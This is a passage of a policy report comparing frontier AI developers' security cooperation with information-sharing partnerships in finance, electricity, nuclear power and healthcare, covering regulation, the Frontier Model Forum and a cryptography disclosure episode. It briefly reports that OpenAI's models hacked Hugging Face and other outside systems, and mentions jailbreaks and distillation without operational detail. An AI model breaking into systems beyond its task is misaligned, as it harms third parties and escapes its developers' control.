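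Strong sectors have the same complaints. NIAC (2021), a later report by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, focused on energy, finance and communications, three of the sectors with the best reputations. It found that intelligence sharing between government and industry "does not move at the speed required" for the most serious threats. The council proposed a new center where company experts and intelligence analysts would work side by side, day and night. Most of the council's members were executives from infrastructure companies, who would have benefited from better access to intelligence, but the federal agencies' own answers support them.

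Shared faults can't by themselves explain the differences between sectors, but they hurt some sectors more than others. Only people with security clearances can attend a classified briefing, and CISA had about 2,000 active clearances for people in private companies in 2024. Other agencies grant clearances too, but a large bank is much more likely to have cleared staff than a town water system with five employees. Concentrated sectors may therefore look better at cooperating than they are, because they have better access to classified information.

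Money works in the same way. Thirteen of the 21 organisations said that a lack of funds and staff limited sharing. CISA officials pointed out that a utility with little money may sensibly replace outdated equipment before it spends time reporting threats.

### Which traits survive

The most useful evidence comes from sectors that changed in one respect but otherwise stayed much the same, and from pairs of sectors that differ mainly in one trait. None of these comparisons fully isolates the effect of one trait, but together they allow a rough ranking of the traits.

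| Rank | Trait | Best evidence for it | Best evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A threat that hurts the firms themselves | Food companies' first ISAC closed for lack of warnings to share, and their second grew amid ransomware attacks | Electricity companies all feared blackouts, but one still neglected its trees in 2003 |
| 2 | A regulatory backstop | Electricity and pipeline companies faced binding security duties only after voluntary action had failed | Cyber Threat Alliance members share without one, and fear of fines discourages candour |
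| 3 | Similar operations | Water organised better than healthcare, although both have tens of thousands of operators | Similar water utilities left the same default passwords in place |
| 4 | Few or very large firms | Large banks and phone carriers founded and paid for their own groups | Spies got into almost all the major carriers |
| 5 | An established trade association | Associations carried the finance ISAC's alerts to about 8,000 firms | Food had strong associations when its first ISAC failed |

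Threat comes first because it helps to explain changes over time as well as differences between sectors. Food is the best example, although other things besides the number of attacks had changed by the industry's second attempt at a partnership. The threat also has to hurt the firms that could stop it, but much of the damage from Salt Typhoon fell on others.

Regulation would rank first if the goal were to make firms spend money on protection, but the threat of rules has to be believable, and for pipelines before 2021 it was not. Regulation matters less for sharing warnings and can even do harm.

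Similarity ranks above concentration as a predictor of success because of the contrast between the water and healthcare sectors, but water's long relationship with its regulator makes that contrast weaker evidence than it seems.

The order of the middle three traits is uncertain, and one good new study could change it. The last-place ranking of established associations is more certain, because both strong and weak sectors had them.

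## Does the frontier AI industry have these traits?

Frontier AI clearly has one of these traits, because a handful of very large companies dominate it. It is much less clear whether the industry has the two highest-ranked traits, a threat that hurts the firms themselves and a believable regulatory backstop.

### How many frontier developers are there?

Most estimates of the number of frontier AI companies fall between five and ten. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) refers to roughly five frontier labs. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield thought governments could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Training a leading model takes an enormous data centre full of scarce chips, and he expected the cost to reach billions of dollars and then tens of billions.

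Whether the frontier AI industry has these traits depends on whose list of companies is used. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, on 29 September 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) also lists six companies with seats on the board of the Forum, the industry's own safety and security body.

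| Company | Main role | Signed the accord | On the Forum's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developer | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Developer | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Developer, cloud provider, chip designer | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Developer | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Developer | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Chip maker | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Cloud provider, developer | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Cloud provider, chip designer, developer | No | Yes |

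Only four companies are on both lists. The most important absence is Elon Musk's xAI, which trains frontier models but had no seat on the Forum's board.

OpenAI and Anthropic run much of their work on cloud providers' computers, so they rely on those providers to help protect their model weights. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions in Anthropic. Google is therefore Anthropic's supplier, part-owner and competitor. These ties give the companies practice in working together on security, but they may also require a developer to explain its weaknesses to a rival.

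The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Belfield noted that many steps in the AI supply chain had only one to three companies. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers made each of the sensitive goods controlled by the main group of nuclear exporting countries.

### How alike are they?

The developers' core operations are very similar. Each trains large neural networks on thousands of specialised chips, stores the resulting weights on servers, and sells access to the model over the internet. A flaw in the software that manages those chips could affect most developers, so a warning from one would be useful to the rest.

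Frontier AI companies differ in how much of their computing infrastructure they own and whether they publish their model weights. Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, while Anthropic rents most of its computing capacity. Meta built its reputation in AI on open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company has no reason to guard weights it has already published, but it still has to protect its unreleased models and research.

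Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot also train powerful models and publish many of the weights. They would be hard to include in any partnership with the US government, which regards some Chinese firms as part of the threat. A partnership could therefore include every American developer and still leave out companies whose models people use all over the world.

The group may also become harder to define. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that training no longer determines what a model can do, because developers can get more out of a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers or by connecting it to tools. They can also compress some abilities into models that run on ordinary hardware. Belfield had conceded that the case for focusing on a few giant companies would weaken if better methods made huge training runs less important.

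For now, frontier AI scores high on concentration and fairly high on similarity. Of the established sectors, nuclear power is the closest match.

### What do they compete over?

The frontier AI industry differs from nuclear power in how directly its companies compete. Most US nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies that could not take each other's customers. AI developers sell close substitutes, and many business customers can switch between them by changing a few lines of code.

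Frontier AI companies also compete for researchers. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Researchers who change jobs take knowledge of training methods with them, so hiring from a rival can look like spying on it. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied the allegation.

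The companies distrust each other as customers too. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models for breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' systems was standard industry practice.

Competition can sometimes push companies towards better security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, pointed out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a safety practice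 whether or not they care about it, so competitors may get a false idea of what attracts staff.

Amodei also accepted that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". Security work can delay a developer, and time is very valuable in this industry. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Anthropic put off training its next model from November 2026 to January, partly to improve the security of its weights. A rival that skipped such a delay could gain about six weeks.

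### Which security information is also a commercial secret?

As in other sectors, developers lose little by sharing details of an outside attacker, such as the addresses and payment methods behind a group of fake accounts. Other security information gives away much more about the business:

- **How the weights are protected.** A detailed account would reveal how a developer arranges its chips and data centres, which affects how cheaply it can train and run models.
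- **How it detects misuse.** Knowing what triggers an alarm would help attackers to avoid it, and might tell a competitor how many customers the developer has and what they do.
- **What an unreleased model can do.** A warning that a new model can break into well-defended networks also tells rivals how far ahead its developer is.

An AI developer's most important warnings may reveal its most closely guarded commercial secrets, because the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones that make it valuable. Banking and electricity have no real equivalent to this problem. A bank, for example, can report a new kind of fraud without revealing next year's products. Commercial rivalry therefore puts the AI industry in a worse position than the sectors whose partnerships reviewers admired.

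### What are attackers after?

Anyone who obtains a stolen model can run it without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals for governments, describes weights and training systems as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states. It calls for developers to protect themselves against insiders as well as outsiders.

Frontier AI companies' models are becoming more valuable targets for theft. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 November 2026 that its unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts said the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, but a thief who took those models would have something that no customer could buy. The article also reports that many employees at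 OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released.

AI developers had weak security in 2024. That year RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels for them. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal staff but not the most capable states. That assessment is more than two years old, and developers may have improved their security since.

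The insider threat to AI companies is well documented. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while working with Chinese start-ups. The pages would help a competitor build similar systems but did not include a finished model.

Leaks can also start with people a developer trusts. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers.

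Distillation (training a copy on a model's answers) does not require a break-in and is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude in order to distill it. The copy is usually worse than the original, and copiers can be hard to distinguish from very busy customers.

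### Does a theft at one developer hurt the others?

Nuclear companies inspected each other because an accident at one plant threatened all of them. The theft of one AI model could likewise threaten all developers, but it could also help the victim's competitors.

Suppose a thief steals the model weights of one of five leading developers. Worried customers leave the victim, and each of the other four gains 10. The thief might also use the model for an attack so serious that governments and customers turn against the whole industry, which would cost each of the four 200. They lose on balance only if the chance of such an attack is above 5 percent (10/200). If the thief also sells cheap access to the stolen model, costing each of the four another 4, the threshold falls to 3 percent (6/200).

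A developer's interest in its rivals' security depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. The leading developers say publicly that the risks are serious, which suggests they should care a great deal about each other's defences. But their sales teams may care more about winning customers in the short term.

Secrecy weakens the shared interest further, because a breach that nobody hears about can't damage the reputation of the rest of the industry. The public knew about Three Mile Island within days, whereas a theft of weights can stay hidden for years, even from the victim. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology, though not its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, and the breach became widely known only when the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024.

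Developers have a better reason to cooperate against distillation. A cheap copy of one developer's model competes with every developer's products, and the same network of fake accounts can move from one company to the next, as the attackers of bank websites did in 2012.

The same attackers want to steal from all frontier AI developers, so the shared threat is strong in that sense. But a developer may not suffer when someone steals from a rival, so the threat is only moderate in the sense that mattered most in other sectors.

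### What does the law already require?

No US federal law sets security standards specifically for frontier models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government how they protected the weights of their largest models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI and concluded that voluntary commitments were the mechanism actually operating for the most capable systems, and that they had the weakest institutional design of the six. Rost rated the arrangements alone and presented the patterns in the ratings as hypotheses.

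California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights from theft by insiders or outsiders. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow the company's own framework.

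California's law lets each company choose how much security is enough. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model only to study it, the developer would not have to report the theft under that provision.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

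The European Union has the strictest rules. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that Ansari lists as in force. Developers of such models must adequately protect the model and the physical equipment it depends on. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

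A code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. Signatories must state which attackers, including insiders, their defences are meant to stop, and must report a serious breach, such as a theft of model weights, within five days. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds any developer that offers a qualifying model in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

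### What has Congress proposed?

Members of Congress have proposed several federal laws. A June 2026 draft bill would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years and extended the 2015 information-sharing law through fiscal year 2035 (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July, with sponsors from both parties. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

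Anthropic wrote its own draft bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

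Amodei published a stronger proposal on 30 November. It has five principles:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, internal use or further training if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
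4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, a much more capable model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next one.
5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Protecting weights is not one of the five. Amodei mentioned it while discussing how to stay ahead of China, alongside export controls and a crackdown on distillation. But evaluators with employee-like access could presumably examine a company's security too, which would bring the industry closer to the inspections that nuclear plant operators accept.

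Amodei's main argument for compulsory rules was that one company's defection could put the public at risk even if every other developer behaved well. The electricity industry learned this from the 2003 blackout. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep developers liable for harm they carelessly cause.

### Who objects?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large developers could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many companies that adapt small models for business customers could not. VandeHei and Allen replied that small models carry risks too, especially when people can download and modify them.

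Sacks's objection is weaker for security than for testing in general. A rule that covered only developers with large training runs and revenues, as California's does, would exempt most small companies. But leading developers know the subject best and would have a lot of influence over the rule's details.

Critics on the other side think Amodei asks for too little. Mowshowitz supported his positions on state laws and liability but called Anthropic's idea of the "top" in its race to the top "woefully inadequate". Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

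However, several of Anthropic's competitors want some form of binding limits. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and said developers should prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that week there was "no path forward without regulation".

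### Is the regulatory backstop believable?

Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Amodei had asked for compulsory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), but Trump's executive order on AI does not require it. Congress had passed no new AI law in the eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown in September.

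The Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and say AI will be a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed, and that an override was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that Republicans would cooperate, because they had seen the consequences of doing nothing.

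The White House has not entirely ruled out regulation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that it was considering whether to give the September accord legal force. A serious incident could also change minds about regulation quickly, as the Colonial attack did for pipelines.

But TSA could act quickly then because it already had the power to issue orders. No federal agency has equally clear power to make developers protect their model weights, although export-control law might provide part of it. Congress would probably have to act first, and by then the stolen model would be in use.

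The threat of regulation encourages companies to cooperate only if they want to avoid it, so it has little effect on developers that have asked to be regulated. The president's position can also reassure companies that oppose regulation.

The backstop is believable in Europe, limited in California and New York, and weak at the US federal level. European law could do a lot to support an American partnership, since nearly all the leading developers want to sell in Europe. But it makes developers answer to the European Commission and does not build their relationship with the US agencies that know most about the attackers.

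### What kind of association is the Frontier Model Forum?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum identifies good safety and security practices, supports research and helps members share information. It is legally a US trade association but does not lobby, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. In this respect it resembles INPO more than the chemical industry's association.

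To join, a company must show that it can develop or widely deploy frontier models, has a track record on safety, and intends to contribute. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least a year. This definition is deliberately broad enough to include companies slightly behind the leaders.

The Forum is small. Its operating revenue, most or all of it from members' fees, was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is about $500,000 for each of its six members, a tenth of INPO's budget per member. The Forum also manages what remains of a $12 million research fund that its founders set up with several philanthropists. Its annual report does not give the number of staff.

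The Forum's powers are weaker still. Its annual report mentions technical guidance, expert meetings and an agreement to share information, but no inspections, grades or fines. The Forum can turn away a company that doesn't meet its criteria, but developers can sell models, buy chips and get insurance without belonging to it. They therefore have much less to lose by leaving than INPO's members do.

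The board's make-up also suggests that the body was built mainly for policy work. In December 2025, most of its six directors worked in policy, public affairs or responsible AI, and none was their company's head of security. By contrast, the phone carriers' new ISAC is run by the security chiefs of its eight founding companies. Policy staff can negotiate an agreement, but the security team is usually the first to know about an intrusion.

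The Forum can still be effective. Its working groups include technical experts, and in late 2026 it released a shared method for rating how dangerous it is when someone bypasses a model's safeguards against cyberattacks. It quoted supporters from five member companies, all but Meta, and invited public comments until 21 December. The Forum scores low to medium as an established association because, although most leading developers belong, it is three years old, has little money and can't compel anyone.

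### Who leads for the government?

AI is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, so no department has the formal job of working with AI developers on their security. The developers fit most naturally into the IT sector, which CISA leads. Their main contact for testing models is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed by the Trump administration in 2025.

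Trump added another body in October 2026, a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. This could help, because intelligence agencies know more than anyone else in government about the spies who might steal model weights, but it also gives developers one more office to deal with.

CAISI's ability to do more would depend on its staff and legal powers. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal to require CAISI tests before each release and found that the agency could not have blocked a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could have released the model anyway.

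The government's relations with individual developers have been erratic. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label more often associated with foreign adversaries, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time.

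Anthropic signed the White House accord seven months later, so the quarrel did not end all cooperation. But a company that has been through such a quarrel may hesitate to tell federal officials about an embarrassing breach. Its competitors may hesitate too, because they have seen how quickly a disagreement on one subject can spread to others.

Musk's relations with the president have been just as changeable. During a public quarrel in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies, but the two later made up. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October 2026 lawmakers and White House officials increasingly saw AI industry leaders as a political liability.

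The nuclear and financial industries built trust with officials over decades, under presidents of both parties. AI developers have had a few years to do so, during which the agency responsible for testing changed its name and purpose.

### Frontier AI beside four older sectors

The table compares frontier AI with three sectors whose partnerships reviewers rated as strong and one, healthcare, that they rated as weak.

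| Trait | Frontier AI | Finance | Electricity | Nuclear power | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | About 5 to 10 | More than 8,000 banks and credit unions, plus others | About 3,000 | 22 INPO members | Hundreds of thousands |
| Weight of the largest | Very high | High | High | Very high | Low |
| Similarity | Fairly high | Medium | High | High | Low |
| Rivalry | Very strong | Strong | Mostly weak | Mostly weak | Varies |
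| Threat that hurts the firms themselves | Medium | High | High | High | Low in 2006, high since ransomware |
| Regulatory backstop | Real in Europe, weak in Washington | Strong | Strong | Strong | Medium |
| Association | Young and small | Long established | Long established | Strong, with inspections | Many, with no single voice |
| Lead agency | Unsettled | Treasury | Energy | Homeland Security, plus its own regulator | Health and Human Services |

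The rating for threat is the most open to dispute. Someone who expects a stolen model to cause a disaster would rate it high, because governments would then restrict every developer. Someone who expects a thief mainly to sell cheap copies might rate it medium, and someone who expects customers to move to a safer competitor would rate it low. No public disaster of this kind has occurred to settle the question.

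The number of firms in the frontier AI industry depends on how the industry is defined. About five companies, all American, train the best models. Including the cloud providers and chip makers that help protect the model weights brings the total to eight or more. If Chinese developers are also included, the group as a whole could not share secrets with the US government.

People will also disagree about how strong the backstop is. In the EU it could reasonably be called strong, since the Commission can already impose large fines. US officials who want developers to report thefts to the government have much less to threaten them with.

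## What have voluntary security arrangements among frontier AI developers achieved?

Frontier AI developers have made voluntary promises about security since July 2023, so there is a short record to compare with the industry's traits. If having a few similar firms were enough, developers would by now share every kind of security information and guard their models well. If firms mainly do what benefits them, they should have done the cheap things early and the expensive things late:

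1. Developers should start sharing information about outside attackers early, because it costs them little and the same attackers target all of them.
2. They should be slow to disclose their own weaknesses, and do so mostly when an outsider already knows.
3. Costly protection, especially of model weights, should lag, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.
4. Warnings about what unreleased models can do should also come late, because they reveal commercial secrets.

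Anyone who writes these predictions in 2026 already knows roughly what happened, so a good fit proves less than it would have in 2023.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to share information about dangers with each other and with governments, to encourage outsiders to report flaws, and to protect unreleased model weights, among other things. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

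Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them, using each company's own published documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

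The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. The three indicators for this commitment were security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three, and eleven companies met none.

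The scores for individual indicators show a similar order to the predictions:

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Belongs to a body meant for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a body that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

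All 16 companies described their models' abilities, which also helps to advertise the models. All 16 also belonged to an information-sharing body because they had joined a consortium run by the government's AI Safety Institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

Companies also scored badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The average was 34 percent, and eight companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues found this surprising, since a company that wants people to report flaws has good reason to advertise the reward.

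The average score for model weights understates how well frontier developers did, because the 16 companies include Adobe, Salesforce and others that mostly don't train frontier models. Based on the published scores, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged about 44 percent, which is higher but still low.

More importantly, the study scored companies on what they disclosed rather than what they did, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. A developer that guarded its weights well but disclosed nothing about it could score zero, while one that published a good policy could score well without following it. Companies also have a better reason to stay silent about security than about almost anything else. Wang and colleagues accepted this, but pointed out that at least one company had met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably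 have disclosed more without helping anyone steal their weights.

Forum members averaged 74 percent and the other companies 41 percent, but this doesn't mean that membership improved them. The Forum seems to have attracted companies that disclose more, whereas the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme attracted dirtier companies than average. The Forum's members were also among the earliest to sign the commitments, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

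### What has changed since 2024

Some of the zero scores are probably out of date, because California law now requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights. A new round of scoring would therefore partly measure compliance with that law.

In September 2026, six companies signed a newer White House accord. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

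Outside evaluators could correct the main fault that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments, which was that nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept them. The accord is also better targeted, since all but one of its signatories train frontier models. They include xAI, which had not signed the 2023 commitments. But the accord is only a page long, which leaves little room for detail about what the evaluators should examine or who should see the results. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters that it was only "a start".

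### Sharing through the Forum

In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed an agreement to share security information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. It covers three kinds of information:

- **Flaws in models.** These include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and tampering with training data.
- **Threats to models.** These include the people trying to gain unauthorised access, their methods and the technical signs they leave.
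- **Dangerous capabilities.** These include a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act without human control.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections of their information-sharing agreement with their lawyers, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. They limited it to serious risks to national security and public safety. Only members can take part, and the Forum still had the same six members in June 2026, according to testimony by its director, Meserole (2026), so xAI remained outside.

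In its cautious early trials, the Forum notified researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks Anthropic had found and about OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models. Both companies published this material, so they gave up very little by sharing it with rivals.

About a year after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use requests, such as biology questions that could come from a researcher or a terrorist. The Forum also planned to try sharing with other frontier companies.

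The update does not give the number of warnings or an example of a member fixing a flaw because of one. The Forum has clearly got firms to join, which is one step on the ladder of success measures. It also says that members contribute information and that this information has helped them, but outsiders cannot verify either claim.

Jailbreaks are weaknesses in a developer's own product, so they complicate the prediction that developers will hide their own weaknesses. But outsiders find many jailbreaks, and the same one often works on several companies' models, so a developer loses little by admitting to one. It would lose far more by telling its rivals that a spy had copied its training methods. The published terms would let a member describe such an attack, but they mention no duty to do so and no minimum contribution like the Cyber Threat Alliance's.

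Developers have an even clearer common interest in stopping distillation. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* describes joint action by leading developers against it, and says that a distilled copy may reach 80 to 90 percent of the original model's performance with far less computing power.

It is hard to tell how well the joint effort works, because publishing the signs used to detect copying would help copiers avoid detection. Eleven months after the Forum's members signed their agreement, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of large-scale copying, which suggests that the agreement alone was not enough.

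Rivals also find it easy to make public appeals about outside attackers. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, warned in a letter of a "narrowing window" to prepare for attacks that use AI (Coker, 2026, *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*). They called for shared knowledge and tools, and for frontier developers to give defenders responsible access to their models. Many of those defenders are potential customers, so little in the letter conflicted with the developers' interests.

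### Admitting their own failures

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). This is the closest the AI industry has come to the peer review used in nuclear power, but it was much less intrusive. Each company tested publicly available models, looking for invented facts and unintended behaviour rather than weak defences against theft.

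It was still a real concession between rivals. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its models at about the same time, which shows that the two companies could cooperate on a narrow technical task during a commercial dispute.

Developers disclosed more in 2026, but mostly after outsiders had become involved. In July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said in a late August report that it could have prevented the hack by reacting sooner, according to *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026). The admission was useful, but OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret because the victim was another company. A month later the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

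By contrast, OpenAI kept quiet about the 2023 break-in to its internal messages, in which no other company was a victim.

### The cryptography episode

The best test of cooperation with government concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. A way to break it would be very valuable to spies, and competitors would learn from it how good the developer's unreleased models are.

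In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing such work openly. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a new type of digital signature, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

At least three developers privately told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it.

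*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) reports that two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, with Anthropic on hold since October. But VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had.

The public learned of the problem in a confusing week. On 2 December the NSA urged organisations to upgrade their encryption immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies backed the call, but officials said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), cryptocurrency prices plunged and even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger. On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their research at the NSA's request.

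Two days later the companies said in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. According to the statement, they had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods. They did not announce a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

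This was a considerable success for voluntary cooperation. Developers gave sensitive information to the agency best able to judge it, the information stayed secret for months, and the government used what it learned to warn everyone else. Few of the older partnerships have produced such a clear case of somebody acting on a private warning. OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to upgrade their systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

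However, this secret was unusually easy to share. The weaknesses were in mathematics that everybody uses, not in the developers' own defences, so reporting them made the companies look capable and responsible. The NSA also doesn't sell AI models, so a developer can tell it about a new ability without helping a competitor, provided the agency keeps the secret.

### How voluntary was it?

No known law required the developers to pause, but they had reason to think that refusing would hurt them. On 12 June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and a safeguarded version called Fable 5. Anthropic said the trigger was only a narrow jailbreak. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. The administration has privately rejected or pulled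 back several other models, a practice VandeHei likened to "a secret regulatory regime".

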